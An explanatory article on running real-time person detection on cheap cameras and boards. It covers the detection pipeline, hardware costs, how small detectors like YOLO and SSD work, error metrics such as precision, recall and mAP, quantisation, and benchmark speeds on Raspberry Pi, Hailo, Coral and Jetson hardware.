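# Real-time person detection on low-cost cameras: accuracy, false alarms, privacy and civil liberties

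## What is a person-detecting camera, and what makes it cheap?

A person-detecting camera is a video camera combined with a program that continuously analyses the picture and reports when a person appears. The program detects that someone is there, and usually where in the picture, but does not identify them. Householders use these cameras to find out when someone is at the door, and firms use them to guard a yard or a storeroom after hours. The case for automating this work is that people are bad at monitoring video. Sabri and Li (2021), in *Low-cost intelligent surveillance system based on fast CNN*, describe control rooms with fifty or more screens, where they expect an operator's attention to drop considerably after twenty minutes. If nobody watches the screens, the recordings serve only as evidence afterwards.

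This kind of continuous analysis used to need a large computer or a remote server. In late 2026, a camera module with its own neural-network chip and a small computer to run it together cost about $80.

### One visit to a front door

A camera's image sensor, a chip covered with a grid of light-sensitive cells, produces a rapid series of still pictures, or frames, each a table of numbers for brightness and colour. If a courier takes twenty seconds to walk up a garden path, put down a parcel and leave, a camera running at thirty frames a second records 600 frames of the visit, more than person detection needs. Frigate's *Video pipeline*, part of the manual for a widely used home recording program, describes the usual way to reduce the work. The camera supplies a high-resolution and a low-resolution version of its video, and the software typically analyses the smaller one at perhaps five frames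 a second, which reduces the courier's visit to a hundred frames.

The software then checks for motion by comparing frames and marking the areas where pixels have changed. This needs no neural network, so monitoring an empty path takes very little computation. A courier triggers the check, but so can a swaying branch or a car's headlights. Frigate merges the changed areas into larger regions and runs the detector only on those.

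The detector is a neural network, a program whose numerical settings are learned from labelled examples. For each object it finds, it outputs a box, a label such as "person" or "dog", and a confidence score, which is higher for more certain detections. The owner or the manufacturer sets a threshold, the score above which a detection counts. The courier might score 0.3 while half hidden by the hedge and 0.9 at the door, and a coat on a washing line might also score 0.3. With a threshold of 0.25, the coat counts as a person. Raising the threshold to 0.5 excludes the coat but also misses the courier's first seconds on the path.

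*On-Device Generative AI for GDPR-Compliant Visual Monitoring* (Schappacher-Tilp, Kaehling and colleagues, 2026) gives real settings for these steps, from a prototype at a university of applied sciences in Graz. The prototype ran a detector with a threshold of 0.25 on a Raspberry Pi 5, a single-board computer (a small computer on one circuit board). Its software took frames of 2,028 by 1,520 pixels, cut out the centre and shrank it to 640 by 640. If the cut is the largest square that fits, the detector never receives the left and right edges, a quarter of the picture's width in total, and it will miss anyone who stays there.

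If the detector finds the courier in ninety of the hundred frames, the owner does not want ninety messages. Tracking software therefore links boxes that lie close together in successive frames and fills short gaps in detection. This groups the detections into an event, which is one continuous occurrence, such as a visit to the door, that may span many frames. The Graz prototype uses a simpler rule. It compares the number of people in each frame with the number in the frame before, and registers an arrival when the count rises from zero and a departure when it returns to zero. Three further event types cover a change in the number of people and the appearance or disappearance of an object. After each event, the program suppresses repeats of the same kind for five seconds. The rule needs little computation, but missed detections can create false events. If the detector loses the courier for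 a single frame ten seconds into the visit, the program registers a departure and a second arrival.

An event can trigger an alert, usually a message on a phone. In Graz, a small language model on the same board took about 43 seconds to write the text ("One individual has entered the monitored area"). Schappacher-Tilp and colleagues recommend a fixed template when the alert has to arrive within a second.

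Storage is the last step, and systems differ most here, even when their detection steps are much the same. Frigate saves clips and snapshots according to rules the owner sets, which can leave weeks of video. The Graz program discards each frame once the detector has processed it and keeps only a short text log.

### Where the analysis runs

The detector can run on a chip in the camera, either in or beside the sensor. It can also run on a box in the building, such as a recorder or a single-board computer, that receives video from several cameras over the local network. Or it can run on a remote server, often called the cloud, that receives the video over the internet. A computer in or at the camera that analyses the video itself instead of sending it away is called an edge device.

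Le, Le and Vo (2026), in *A Hardware-Aware Comprehensive Study of Edge Vision Deployment*, give four reasons for moving the analysis to the edge: quick and predictable responses, operation without a network connection, no recurring charges for sending continuous video, and privacy. A remote server, however, can run far larger neural networks than a small board, and its operator can replace them without touching the camera.

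Many systems divide the work between a local device and a server. The system in *IoT-powered surveillance* (Rahman, Das and colleagues, 2026) detects and tracks people on a Raspberry Pi 4B with a Google Coral accelerator, a chip built to run neural networks quickly, and uses Azure, Microsoft's cloud service, for long-term storage, further analysis and a viewing dashboard. In another common design, the camera checks for motion and uploads short clips, which a server searches for people. The Graz design sends only a text alert out of the building. "On-device detection" therefore describes only where the detector runs, and a buyer has to ask separately where the video goes.

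### What the hardware costs

The cheapest tier is the microcontroller, a very small, low-power chip with no full operating system. Raspberry Pi's *There's a computer for that* lists the company's RP2350 from $0.80 per unit, and in December 2025 Raspberry Pi gave the price of the Pico, a complete microcontroller board, as $4. Memory is the obstacle. Chips in this class typically have less than a megabyte of working memory, as Le and colleagues note, while a single colour frame of 640 by 640 pixels takes up 1.2 megabytes before the network starts processing it. A microcontroller therefore has to work with much smaller pictures, such as a grey image of 96 by 96 pixels, which needs about nine kilobytes.

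One step up, the sensor module does the inference, meaning it runs a trained network on new data. Raspberry Pi's $70 AI Camera, built around Sony's IMX500 sensor, works with every Raspberry Pi model. Raspberry Pi reports that inference performance is the same on a $10 Raspberry Pi Zero computer as on a Raspberry Pi 4, because the network runs inside the module.

A Raspberry Pi 5 with an ordinary camera attached can also run a detector on its general-purpose processor. The version with one gigabyte of memory costs $45. But general-purpose processors are poorly suited to the work. According to Le and colleagues, moving numbers between memory and processor often accounts for over 60% of the energy such a system uses to run image networks. Many accelerators pass the numbers through a grid of small arithmetic units, so each number is used in several calculations before it returns to memory. In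 Graz, an add-on accelerator cut the detector's time per frame from about two seconds to 65 milliseconds.

Raspberry Pi sells accelerator boards for the Raspberry Pi 5 that perform up to 13 or 26 trillion operations per second (TOPS). Prices start at $70, and the faster version cost $110 at launch. Actual speed can fall below these peak figures because the accelerator can sit idle while the host computer prepares or transfers the next picture. A newer board with 8 GB of its own memory costs $200, according to Raspberry Pi, but it is meant for language models and models that describe pictures in words, which person detection alone does not require.

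The Jetson Orin Nano, which combines a processor and a graphics chip on one board, is at the top of the low-cost range. NVIDIA's *Jetson Orin Nano Super Developer Kit* page lists the kit at $399, with a peak of 67 TOPS and a power draw of 7 to 25 watts. The price was $499 at launch in 2023 and fell to $249 in December 2024 before rising to $399, according to JetsonHacks' *August 2026 Newsletter* (2026). *Nvidia doubles compute for entry-level edge robotics with Jetson Orin Nano 2* (Dotson, 2026) reports that NVIDIA has since announced a successor with twice the computing power.

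| Tier | Example | Price of the parts named | Camera included? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microcontroller | Raspberry Pi Pico | $4 | No |
| Sensor with built-in inference | AI Camera and Raspberry Pi Zero | $80 | Yes |
| Single-board computer alone | Raspberry Pi 5, 1GB | $45 | No |
| Single-board computer with accelerator | Raspberry Pi 5, 1GB, with 13 or 26 TOPS board | $115 or $155 | No |
| Board with graphics chip | Jetson Orin Nano Super kit | $399 | No |

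These are list prices in US dollars, and a power supply, a memory card and a weatherproof case may come on top.

Memory now separates a cheap build from an expensive one. In April 2026 Raspberry Pi reported that the price of the memory type used on its recent boards had risen seven-fold within a year. Its *More memory-driven price rises* (2026) attributes the increase in memory prices to competition from AI data centres for manufacturing capacity. A Raspberry Pi 5 with 16 gigabytes cost $120 until December 2025, according to OMG! Ubuntu's *Raspberry Pi 5 1GB announced* (2025), and now costs $385, according to Upton's *Price rises for some 16GB Raspberry Pi products* (2026). The two-gigabyte version has gone from $50 to $77.50, while the one-gigabyte version still costs $45, according to Upton's *Price increases for 2GB Raspberry Pi 4 and Raspberry Pi 5* (2026). The four-gigabyte version comes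 to $110 and the eight-gigabyte version to $175 when the February and April rises listed by Raspberry Pi and heise online's *Almost all Raspberry Pis are getting more expensive* are added to the December prices.

Person detection avoids most of this because it needs little memory. In the Graz prototype, the detector and its supporting software used 111 megabytes, while the language model that worded the alerts used 3,700. Schappacher-Tilp and colleagues describe monitoring on hardware costing under $100. That figure can cover the accelerator but not their whole machine, since its 16-gigabyte board alone cost $305 that spring. Without the language model, a one-gigabyte board should have enough memory for the rest.

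### Five tasks that people confuse

Motion detection picks up changes in the picture. Person detection determines whether a person is present, and usually where. Tracking follows that person from frame to frame within one camera's view, so that a courier who walks from the gate to the door is counted as one visitor. Re-identification matches a person in view now to someone seen earlier or on another camera. It doesn't require knowing who the person is, because similar clothing and build may be enough to link the person at the back door with the one at the front ten minutes before. Identification determines who the person is, usually by comparing their face with stored records, as some doorbells with face recognition do.

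The tasks differ in what data the system has to keep. A person detector needs only the current frame, while tracking also needs the positions of the last few boxes. Re-identification requires a stored description of each passer-by, and identification requires a collection of data on known people. However good a detector is, somebody has to add software and stored data before it can identify people.

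Descriptions of products and prototypes often blur these distinctions. Sabri and Li list "stranger intrusions" and "identified fugitives" among the events their system should report, but the network at the core of their design sorts objects into classes such as people, cars and guns, so it cannot distinguish a stranger from the owner of the house.

### Counting the errors

A false alarm is an alert raised when no person is present. A missed detection is a person who was present and whom the camera did not report. Take an invented week in which fifty people come to the door and the camera sends sixty alerts:

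| | Person present | No person present |
|---|---|---|
| Alert | 45 | 15 false alarms |
| No alert | 5 missed detections | no natural count |

Precision is the share of reported detections that are real people, here 45 out of 60, or 75%. Recall is the share of people present whom the camera detects, here 45 out of 50, or 90%. Raising the threshold usually increases precision but lowers recall. If it cut the false alarms to 4 but raised the missed detections to 12, precision would rise to 90% and recall would fall to 76%. An alert about the owner coming home counts as correct under these definitions, even if it is unwanted.

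A plain "accuracy" percentage is of little use for judging such a camera. The cell without a number can't be filled in, because nobody can count visits that did not happen. Frames can be counted instead, but very few of them contain a person. At five frames a second, a week has about three million frames, and fifty visits of twenty seconds fill only 5,000 of them. A camera that never reported anybody would therefore be right on 99.8% of frames.

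Much of the technology's history is an attempt to get rid of false alarms. Passive infrared sensors, long used in burglar alarms and porch lights, respond to any warm moving body, including a cat. The motion-triggered cameras that hobbyists and researchers later built on the Raspberry Pi respond to any sufficient change in the pixels. The 2021 design by Sabri and Li adds a neural network to the older idea of a motion trigger. An ultrasonic distance sensor detects movement and activates the camera, and the network then classifies whatever moved.

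## How does a small neural network find people in a picture?

The network receives a table of pixel values and returns a short list of boxes with scores. Most of the arithmetic in between is a single operation, convolution, so the amount of computation a convolution needs largely determines how cheap the computer can be.

### Convolution, and a cheaper version of it

A convolution slides a small grid of numbers, called a filter, across the picture. At each position, the computer multiplies every number in the filter by the pixel value underneath it and adds up the products. For example, a 3×3 filter might have −1 down its left column, 0 down the middle and 1 down the right. On an evenly lit wall, the products cancel out and the sum is zero, but the sum is large where a dark coat on the left meets a bright wall on the right. The sums form a new picture, called a feature map, with high values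 wherever the filter's pattern occurs.

Training sets the numbers in these filters. Software runs the network on labelled pictures, measures the errors and adjusts every number slightly to reduce them, repeating this many thousands of times. Each layer applies many filters and produces one feature map, or channel, for each. The next layer's filters extend through all of those channels, so they can respond to combinations, such as edges that form the outline of a head above shoulders. Most networks also shrink the maps in stages, until one cell of a late map summarises a large patch of the original picture.

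The cost follows from counting multiplications. Suppose a layer takes in M channels, produces N channels, uses k×k filters and covers F×F positions. Each of the N filters needs k² × M multiplications at every position, so the layer needs

k² × M × N × F²

A depthwise separable convolution splits this work into two steps. The depthwise step runs one k×k filter over each input channel separately, which takes k² × M × F² multiplications and finds patterns without combining channels. The pointwise step then uses 1×1 filters to mix the M channels at each position into N new ones, which takes M × N × F². Dividing the sum of the two by the ordinary cost gives

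(k² × M × F² + M × N × F²) / (k² × M × N × F²) = 1/N + 1/k²

For a 3×3 filter and 128 output channels, the ratio is 1/128 + 1/9 = 0.119, or about 8.4 times fewer multiplications. With more output channels, the saving approaches nine times but never reaches it.

A depthwise separable convolution is less flexible than an ordinary one because it applies only one pattern filter to each channel. In *MobileNets* (2017), Howard, Zhu and colleagues at Google measured the effect by building the same network both ways. With ordinary convolutions, it needed 4,866 million multiply-and-add operations per picture and sorted 71.7% of test photographs into the right one of a thousand categories. With depthwise separable convolutions, it needed 569 million and got 70.6% right. The number of stored settings also fell from 29.3 million to 4.2 million. Losing about one percentage point of accuracy for an eightfold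 reduction in operations is a good trade on a small board, and Google's follow-up design, *MobileNetV2* (2018), still used depthwise separable convolutions.

### From a grid to a list of boxes

Detection means locating each object in a picture as well as classifying it. Early neural detectors did this in two stages. One program proposed about 2,000 regions that might contain an object, and a network then classified them one by one, which took over 40 seconds per picture. One-stage detectors produce all boxes and labels in a single pass through the network. The two best-known families are YOLO, introduced in *You Only Look Once* (Redmon, Divvala and colleagues, 2015), and SSD, introduced in *SSD* (Liu, Anguelov and colleagues, 2015).

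The original YOLO divides the picture into a grid of 7 by 7 cells, and the cell that contains an object's centre must detect it. Each cell outputs two candidate boxes, which makes 98 for the whole picture. Each box consists of four numbers for position and size and one for confidence. Training pushes that confidence towards zero in empty cells and elsewhere towards the degree of overlap between the candidate and the true box. Each cell also outputs a probability for each of 20 classes, and multiplying the "person" probability by a box's confidence gives the box's score as a person. Since a cell has only one set of class probabilities, it can't detect both a person and a dog whose centres fall inside it, and Redmon's team found that the model had trouble with small objects in groups.

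SSD uses a finer and more varied set of candidates. It places four or six default boxes of fixed shapes, some tall and narrow, some wide and flat, at every cell of six feature maps. For each box, the network outputs a score per class and four corrections that shift and stretch the box to fit the object. The coarser the map, the larger the objects it is used to detect. A picture of 300 by 300 pixels produces 8,732 boxes. When Liu and colleagues took a similar number of boxes from only one map, the benchmark score fell from 74.3 to 62.4. The general image network that supplies the feature maps took about 80% of the running time. Replacing that network with a MobileNet gives SSD-MobileNet, which Le and colleagues list among the detectors used on edge devices.

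YOLO26, which Ultralytics released in January 2026, also works at several scales. It divides a picture of 640 by 640 pixels into grids of 80 by 80, 40 by 40 and 20 by 20 cells and predicts one candidate box per cell, 8,400 in all. Each candidate has four numbers that define the box and a score for each of 80 classes, including "person". If the courier from the earlier example stands at the door, nearly all the candidates score close to zero for "person", and a threshold of 0.25 removes them. Perhaps a dozen remain, all from neighbouring cells and all around the courier.

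Training causes these duplicates. In SSD, every default box that overlaps a labelled person by more than half counts as a correct answer, so the network learns to give several neighbouring boxes high scores for the same person. This gives it more examples to learn from. But a person far from the camera may have a labelled box only a few pixels wide. If that box contains no cell centre, the person contributes nothing to training under the usual rules. According to *Ultralytics YOLO26* (Jocher, Qiu and colleagues, 2026), YOLO26 enlarges such boxes when it selects candidates but still trains the network to output the true size.

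### Overlap and the removal of duplicates

To remove duplicates, the software measures how much two boxes overlap, usually with intersection over union (IoU). This is the area that both boxes cover divided by the area that at least one of them covers. It ranges from 0 for boxes that do not overlap to 1 for identical boxes.

Suppose two boxes are each 100 pixels wide and 200 tall, and the second is shifted 20 pixels to the right of the first. They share an area of 80 × 200 = 16,000 square pixels. Together they cover 20,000 + 20,000 − 16,000 = 24,000 square pixels. The IoU is 16,000 / 24,000, or about 0.67.

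The standard removal procedure, non-maximum suppression (NMS), sorts the remaining boxes by score and keeps the highest-scoring one. It then deletes every other box of the same class whose IoU with that box exceeds a limit, and repeats with the next highest-scoring box left. Liu and colleagues set the limit at 0.45. If the two boxes above score 0.9 and 0.8, NMS keeps the first and deletes the second, because their IoU of 0.67 exceeds 0.45.

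Deleting one box is correct if both show the courier. But if two people walk up the path with one half hidden behind the other, their boxes can overlap just as much, and the procedure deletes the box around one of them. At this size, the boxes must be offset by at least 38 pixels for the procedure to keep both. A higher overlap limit would keep more boxes around partly hidden people, but also more duplicates. Missing the second person hardly matters for a doorbell, which sends the same alert for one visitor or two, but it does matter for a system that counts people.

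YOLO26 can skip the step that removes overlapping boxes. It has two output stages, called heads, that share the rest of the network. During training, the one-to-many head learns from up to ten candidate boxes per labelled person. The one-to-one head treats exactly one candidate as correct, so training lowers the scores of neighbouring candidates. The software then only has to apply the score threshold to at most 300 boxes. A person standing behind someone else is no longer at risk of being removed by an overlap rule, although the network still has to give that person a high score. One correct candidate per person gives the network little to learn from, so Jocher and colleagues start training with most of the weight on the one-to-many head and gradually shift it to the one-to-one head.

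Even so, the one-to-one design seems to need more training data. In *Does YOLO26 Truly Offer Advantages Over Its Predecessors for Edge Deployment?*, Ranjan, Kothawade and colleagues (2026) trained twelve detectors to find live and dead fish in a tank. The two smaller YOLO26 versions needed 1,000 pictures to reach a level of accuracy that the older YOLOv8 reached with 400. With the full set of 2,800 pictures, all twelve performed about equally well.

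YOLO26 now removes duplicate detections unless the user turns this off. According to Ultralytics' *New Release* notes of September 2026, the one-to-many head with NMS became the default to improve accuracy. Ultralytics says that versions converted for the Sony sensor in Raspberry Pi's AI Camera or for Google's Coral accelerator always use this head, because those chips do not support the operations that the other head needs. The $80 camera described earlier can therefore still detect two overlapping visitors as one.

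### What a mAP score measures

Developers compare detectors by mean average precision (mAP), which combines precision and recall over all score thresholds. To compute it, they run the detector on labelled test pictures and rank its detections of each class by score. A detection counts as correct if its IoU with a labelled box reaches a set value, often 0.5, and no higher-ranked detection has already matched that box.

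Suppose the test pictures contain four people and the detector returns five boxes:

| Rank | Score | Correct? | Precision so far | Recall so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.95 | Yes | 1/1 = 1.00 | 1/4 |
| 2 | 0.85 | Yes | 2/2 = 1.00 | 2/4 |
| 3 | 0.60 | No, a coat | 2/3 = 0.67 | 2/4 |
| 4 | 0.50 | Yes | 3/4 = 0.75 | 3/4 |
| 5 | 0.30 | No, a shrub | 3/5 = 0.60 | 3/4 |

Average precision is the mean of the precision values at each point where the detector finds another person, counting zero for anyone it never finds: (1.00 + 1.00 + 0.75 + 0) / 4 = 0.69. Benchmarks differ slightly in how they smooth the precision-recall curve. Mean average precision (mAP) is the mean of this figure over all classes.

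Mistaking the coat for a person lowers the mAP because that detection ranks above a real person. The shrub ranks below every real person detected, so it doesn't affect the mAP, and a hundred more shrubs ranked below it wouldn't either. A detector can therefore have an excellent mAP and still raise many false alarms if its owner sets the threshold too low.

The score also depends heavily on how much overlap the test requires. mAP50 requires an IoU of at least 0.5, while mAP50-95 averages the results at ten thresholds from 0.50 to 0.95. The box in the example above, which is 20 pixels off, passes four of the ten. In the fish tests by Ranjan and colleagues, the smallest YOLO26 scored 94.3% on mAP50 and 71.3% on mAP50-95. The stricter score matters little to an owner who only wants to know whether someone is at the door.

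On COCO, a standard collection of everyday photographs with 80 labelled classes, the smallest YOLO26 reaches a strict mAP of 40.9 with duplicate removal (NMS) and 40.1 without it, according to Ultralytics. Jocher and colleagues present the network as free of NMS, but the summary of their paper gives 40.9, which matches the score with NMS. Both scores are averages over all 80 classes, so they don't measure accuracy for people specifically.

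### Eight-bit numbers

Training normally stores each of a network's settings as a 32-bit number. Quantisation replaces these with 8-bit integers, which can take only 256 values, plus a scale factor that converts them back. If the settings in a layer run from −1 to 1, neighbouring values lie 0.0078 apart. A setting of 0.3 is stored as 38, which converts back to 0.298, and a setting of 0.003 is rounded to zero. The stored network shrinks to a quarter of its size, and the chip can use simpler integer arithmetic. Accelerators such as the Coral run only 8-bit networks.

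The rounding reduces accuracy somewhat. Howard and colleagues measured 70.6% accuracy for the original version of the first MobileNet. Le and colleagues collected results of 69.5% for the network on the Coral accelerator and 70.3% on a Hailo chip. The networks came from different training runs, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests a loss of about one percentage point or less for sorting photographs.

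Detectors may lose more or less than this, depending on the rounding method. If a layer has one extreme setting of 10, a single scale factor for the whole layer makes every step ten times coarser, whereas a separate factor for each channel limits this to the affected channel. Developers can also round after training or simulate the rounding during training so that the network adapts to it. *YOLOBench* (Lazarevich, Grimaldi and colleagues, 2023) compared more than 550 detectors but left out 8-bit results because the effect on accuracy varied with these choices. Ultralytics added simulated rounding for YOLO26 in September 2026, and in its release notes the company says only that this can help 8-bit versions keep more of their accuracy.

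Simpler outputs also help with 8-bit conversion. Earlier YOLO versions typically described each side of a box with 16 numbers, one for each of 16 possible distances, while YOLO26 outputs the distance directly. *Ultralytics YOLO Evolution* (2025) credits this change and the optional removal of NMS with making 8-bit conversion possible at "minimal accuracy loss". The published mAP usually belongs to the original network, so a score measured on the converted network is still more useful for choosing a detector for an 8-bit chip.

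### Yes-or-no classifiers for microcontrollers

Even after quantisation, these networks need more memory than a typical microcontroller has. The 8-bit version of MobileNetV2 needs 1.7 megabytes of working memory at its peak, according to Le and colleagues, and a typical chip has 320 kilobytes. The network therefore has to be made smaller and given a simpler task.

Howard and colleagues describe two ways to shrink the network. Keeping a quarter of the channels in every layer cuts the work from 569 million operations to 41 million. Also reducing the picture from 224 by 224 pixels to 96 by 96 would leave about 7.5 million, by the same arithmetic. The thinner layers alone lower accuracy on the thousand-category test to 50.6%. But deciding whether a picture contains a person is far easier than choosing among a thousand categories, so a small network can still be useful for it.

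Such a network is a classifier, whose last layers average the final feature map over all positions and turn the result into one score for "person". This saves the memory and computation that thousands of candidate boxes would need, and there are no duplicates to remove. But averaging loses each person's location, so the program can't count visitors or report people on the path while ignoring those on the pavement, and it has no boxes to track. Small figures are also a problem because a person who takes up a tenth of the picture's height is less than ten pixels tall in an image 96 pixels high. Developers train these classifiers on collections such as Wake Vision, which labels pictures by whether they contain a person, and measure their precision and recall per picture.

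### Detecting clothes instead of bodies

All these networks rely on a person's shape, which changes with posture. *HitoMi-Cam* (Ono, 2025) cites an estimate that about 85% of the people in the COCO image dataset are upright, so a detector trained on it has few examples of people lying on the ground. Ono, who works at Fujifilm, built a camera that detects clothing fabric instead of shape.

HitoMi-Cam finds people by detecting their clothing, because cotton, polyester and wool reflect red and near-infrared light in characteristic ways. Its four small lenses each have a filter that passes a narrow band of light, centred on 457, 565, 645 or 735 nanometres (blue, green, red and the edge of the infrared), so every pixel has four brightness values. A tiny network with two hidden layers of 16 and 8 units uses these values to classify each pixel separately as clothing or background. The network has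 about 650 settings, compared with 2.5 million in the smallest YOLO26. Ono trained it on measurements of 84 garments and 35 background materials. The software then cleans up this map of clothing pixels and draws a box around each connected patch.

The camera recognised 71 of the 84 garments outdoors in clear weather. Ono then compared it with conventional detectors in three settings. The first set, of general scenes, had 1,200 frames of ordinary people in public places. For the second, a simulated rescue, Ono laid garments on the ground among plants and blue tarpaulins, wetted some of them and filmed from above. The third set showed Ono changing posture rapidly. The table gives average precision with a required IoU of only 0.2, and speed on a Raspberry Pi 5.

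| Method | General scenes | Simulated rescue | Changing postures | Frames per second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HitoMi-Cam | 0.34 | 0.94 | 0.96 | 23.2 |
| MobileNet-V1 detector | 0.69 | 0.41 | 0.46 | 15.4 |
| YOLOv5n (smallest) | 0.86 | 0.51 | 0.76 | 4.7 |
| YOLOv5x (largest) | 0.98 | 0.54 | 0.98 | 0.4 |

The first column is the relevant one for a camera at a front door, and HitoMi-Cam does badly in it. It often found only a shirt or only the trousers, and it merged people who stood close together into a single detection, in one case five of them. HitoMi-Cam had a large advantage in the rescue scenes, but the test favoured it there. The targets were clothes without people in them, so a YOLO model lost points for correctly not labelling them "person". The labelled boxes also enclosed only the clothing, which suits a method that detects clothing. Ono chose the tested network from 42 training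 runs for its low number of false alarms and did not report how much the runs varied.

HitoMi-Cam ran five times as fast as YOLOv5n in this set-up, but that overstates the difference between the methods. HitoMi-Cam processed pictures of 253 by 190 pixels. YOLOv5n ran in PyTorch, a software package made mainly for developing networks, on the general-purpose processor and without quantisation or other optimisation. The MobileNet detector, which used software designed for small devices, reached two thirds of HitoMi-Cam's speed.

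HitoMi-Cam also depends on daylight or other ambient light, and Ono has not verified that it works at night. The user has to photograph a white plate before each scene to correct for the colour of the light. Every detection has a confidence score of 1.0, so users cannot reduce false alarms by raising a threshold. Ono warns that a clothes shop would set it off constantly, and a coat on a washing line should set it off too. Ono proposes using it to supplement conventional detectors. The fabric test would quickly pick out candidate regions, and a shape-based network would examine only those.

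## How fast does detection run on cheap hardware?

Without an accelerator, a Raspberry Pi 5 runs a small detector at roughly three to eight frames a second, depending largely on the software. A $70 accelerator board raises that to about fifteen. Chip makers list hundreds or thousands of frames a second for the same detectors, but a front-door camera needs only about five.

### Eight detectors on nine devices

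*A Comprehensive Evaluation of Deep Learning Object Detection Models* (Alqahtani, Cheema and colleagues, 2024, revised May 2026) provides the broadest comparison. It covers eight detectors on the Raspberry Pi 3, 4 and 5, with and without a Coral USB accelerator, on two Jetson boards, and on a Raspberry Pi 5 with an AI HAT+, Raspberry Pi's own accelerator board (here the $110 version with a Hailo-8 chip). The Jetson Orin Nano had 4 GB of memory and about half the peak speed of the $399 kit.

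Each detector ran as a small web service on the device. A second computer sent it pictures for five minutes, one at a time, and waited for each answer before sending the next picture. The clock ran from the moment the service received a picture until it returned its answer, so network delays did not count. A meter on the power cable recorded five minutes of idling and five minutes of work, and the team calculated

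energy per picture = (energy while working − energy while idle) / number of pictures

Each result is the average of three runs. Accuracy is the mAP score explained earlier, here on a scale from 0 to 100, computed on COCO's 5,000 validation pictures. The table shows two of the eight detectors, with energy in milliwatt-hours (mWh).

| Set-up | Detector | Input size (pixels) | Time per picture | mAP | Energy per picture |
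|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raspberry Pi 5 alone | YOLOv8 Nano | 640 × 640 | 316 ms | 31 | 1.02 mWh |
| Raspberry Pi 5 with Coral | YOLOv8 Nano | 320 × 320 | 21 ms | 16 | 0.47 mWh |
| Raspberry Pi 5 with AI HAT+ | YOLOv8 Nano | 640 × 640 | 76 ms | 32 | 0.20 mWh |
| Jetson Orin Nano | YOLOv8 Nano | 640 × 640 | 16 ms | 31 | 0.13 mWh |
| Raspberry Pi 5 alone | SSD MobileNet V1 | 300 × 300 | 93 ms | 19 | 0.22 mWh |
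| Raspberry Pi 5 with Coral | SSD MobileNet V1 | 300 × 300 | 10 ms | 19 | 0.13 mWh |
| Raspberry Pi 5 with AI HAT+ | SSD MobileNet V1 | 300 × 300 | 89 ms | 17 | 0.21 mWh |
| Jetson Orin Nano | SSD MobileNet V1 | 300 × 300 | 22 ms | 16 | 0.01 mWh |

The Coral ran YOLOv8 Nano fifteen times as fast as the bare Raspberry Pi, but on pictures with a quarter of the pixels. The team had to shrink the pictures to fit the chip, and the mAP fell by half. SSDLite MobileDet, a detector designed for mobile chips, suits the Coral much better, taking 15 ms with an mAP of 30. The AI HAT+ kept the full accuracy of YOLOv8 Nano but hardly sped up SSD MobileNet. The number of objects in a picture made little difference to time or energy, so these speeds should hold on both empty and crowded paths.

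The benchmark is a better source for these boards' accuracy than the survey by Le and colleagues, which copies its timings but gets the YOLOv8 scores wrong for both Jetson boards. The survey lists an mAP of 16, 25 and 32 for the Nano, Small and Medium versions, which are the Coral's scores at 320 pixels. The benchmark reports 31, 39 and 44 for the Jetsons at 640 pixels. Because of this mistake, the survey recommends EfficientDet-Lite2, with an mAP of 32, as the accurate choice for the Orin Nano, even though YOLOv8 Medium scores 44 on that board and takes 50 ms.

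### Why a chip rated at 1,036 frames a second delivers 13

Hailo lists 1,036 frames a second for YOLOv8 Nano on the Hailo-8, according to Le and colleagues. In the benchmark, the same chip and network took 76 ms per picture, or 13 frames a second.

The two figures measure different things. Hailo's figure covers only the chip's processing. The Raspberry Pi also has to decode the compressed picture, resize it and send it to the chip, then turn the chip's output into boxes, remove duplicates and write the answer. A reply in the thread *YOLOv8n real performance didn't expected from Hailo Model Zoo documentation* on Hailo's user forum describes the listed numbers as "raw chip throughput, not application-level FPS".

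The chip also had a faster host computer in Hailo's tests, which Le and colleagues describe as a desktop machine with an Intel Core i5 processor. According to another forum thread, *Low FPS with YOLOv8m @ 640×640 on Raspberry Pi 5*, the official figures come from a machine that feeds the chip over four data lanes, in batches of eight pictures. The Raspberry Pi 5 has one lane, which carries just under a gigabyte a second at best. A colour picture of 640 by 640 pixels takes up 1.2 megabytes, so the lane can deliver about 800 a second, and no software can raise that to 1,036. Batches also don't suit a live camera, because collecting eight pictures at five frames a second takes 1.6 seconds.

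But sending one picture over that lane takes little more than a millisecond, so most of the 76 ms must be spent elsewhere, and Sixfab's *Raspberry Pi 5 AI HAT Benchmark* (2026) helps show where. Sixfab played one video through several accelerators on a Raspberry Pi 5 and timed both the chip and the whole process. MobileNetV2, a network that only classifies pictures, reached 2,396 frames a second on the Hailo-8 chip but 21.5 in the whole process. Each frame took about 46 ms, of which the chip needed less than half a millisecond. Video decoding alone ran at 91 to 122 frames a second, or at most 11 ms per frame, although Sixfab blames it for the slowdown in several places. The other 35 ms or so went into preparing pictures, passing data around and handling results.

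YOLO26 Nano ran at 15.2 frames a second in the same test, or 66 ms per frame. That is 20 ms more than the classifier, and the chip accounts for about half the difference. The rest probably comes from the larger input image and from turning the outputs into bounding boxes.

Sixfab sells a competitor to the Hailo boards, so it has an interest in making them look slow. But its own board ran at only 13.7 frames a second in this test, and its result for the Hailo-8 is close to two others. Alqahtani and colleagues measured 76 ms. Schappacher-Tilp and colleagues measured 65 ms on the prototype in Graz, which has the smaller Hailo-8L chip. They also give 85 to 150 ms for normal operation, so 15 frames a second is the most their system achieved. *Raspberry pi 5 with Hailo-8L Benchmark*, a post in the forum, reports 104 frames a second for the same network on the same type of board in a test of the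 chip alone.

The host matters just as much with other accelerators. Alqahtani and colleagues found that SSD MobileNet on a Coral took 61 ms with the Coral plugged into a Raspberry Pi 3, 12 ms with a Raspberry Pi 4 and 10 ms with a Raspberry Pi 5. Even a data-centre graphics chip can sit idle most of the time. When Ranjan and colleagues ran YOLO26 Nano on an NVIDIA A100, the network took 0.8 of the 11.2 ms per picture. *CucumberVision at the Edge* (2026), which describes a system for measuring cucumbers on a Jetson and a Raspberry Pi, also warns that a detector's speed alone doesn't predict the speed of the whole system.

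For a single camera, a faster chip adds very little speed. In Sixfab's test, the $70 board with the Hailo-8L ran YOLO26 Nano at 14.7 frames a second, against 15.2 for the $110 board. Overlapping the stages helps more, because the Raspberry Pi can prepare the next picture while the chip works on the current one. With eight pictures in progress at once, the $110 board reached 20.3 frames a second, roughly enough for four cameras at five frames a second each. The chip becomes the limit only with larger networks. With overlapping stages, YOLOv8 Large ran at 19.5 frames a second, almost the same as the Hailo-8's 19.6 on its own.

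### Running without an accelerator

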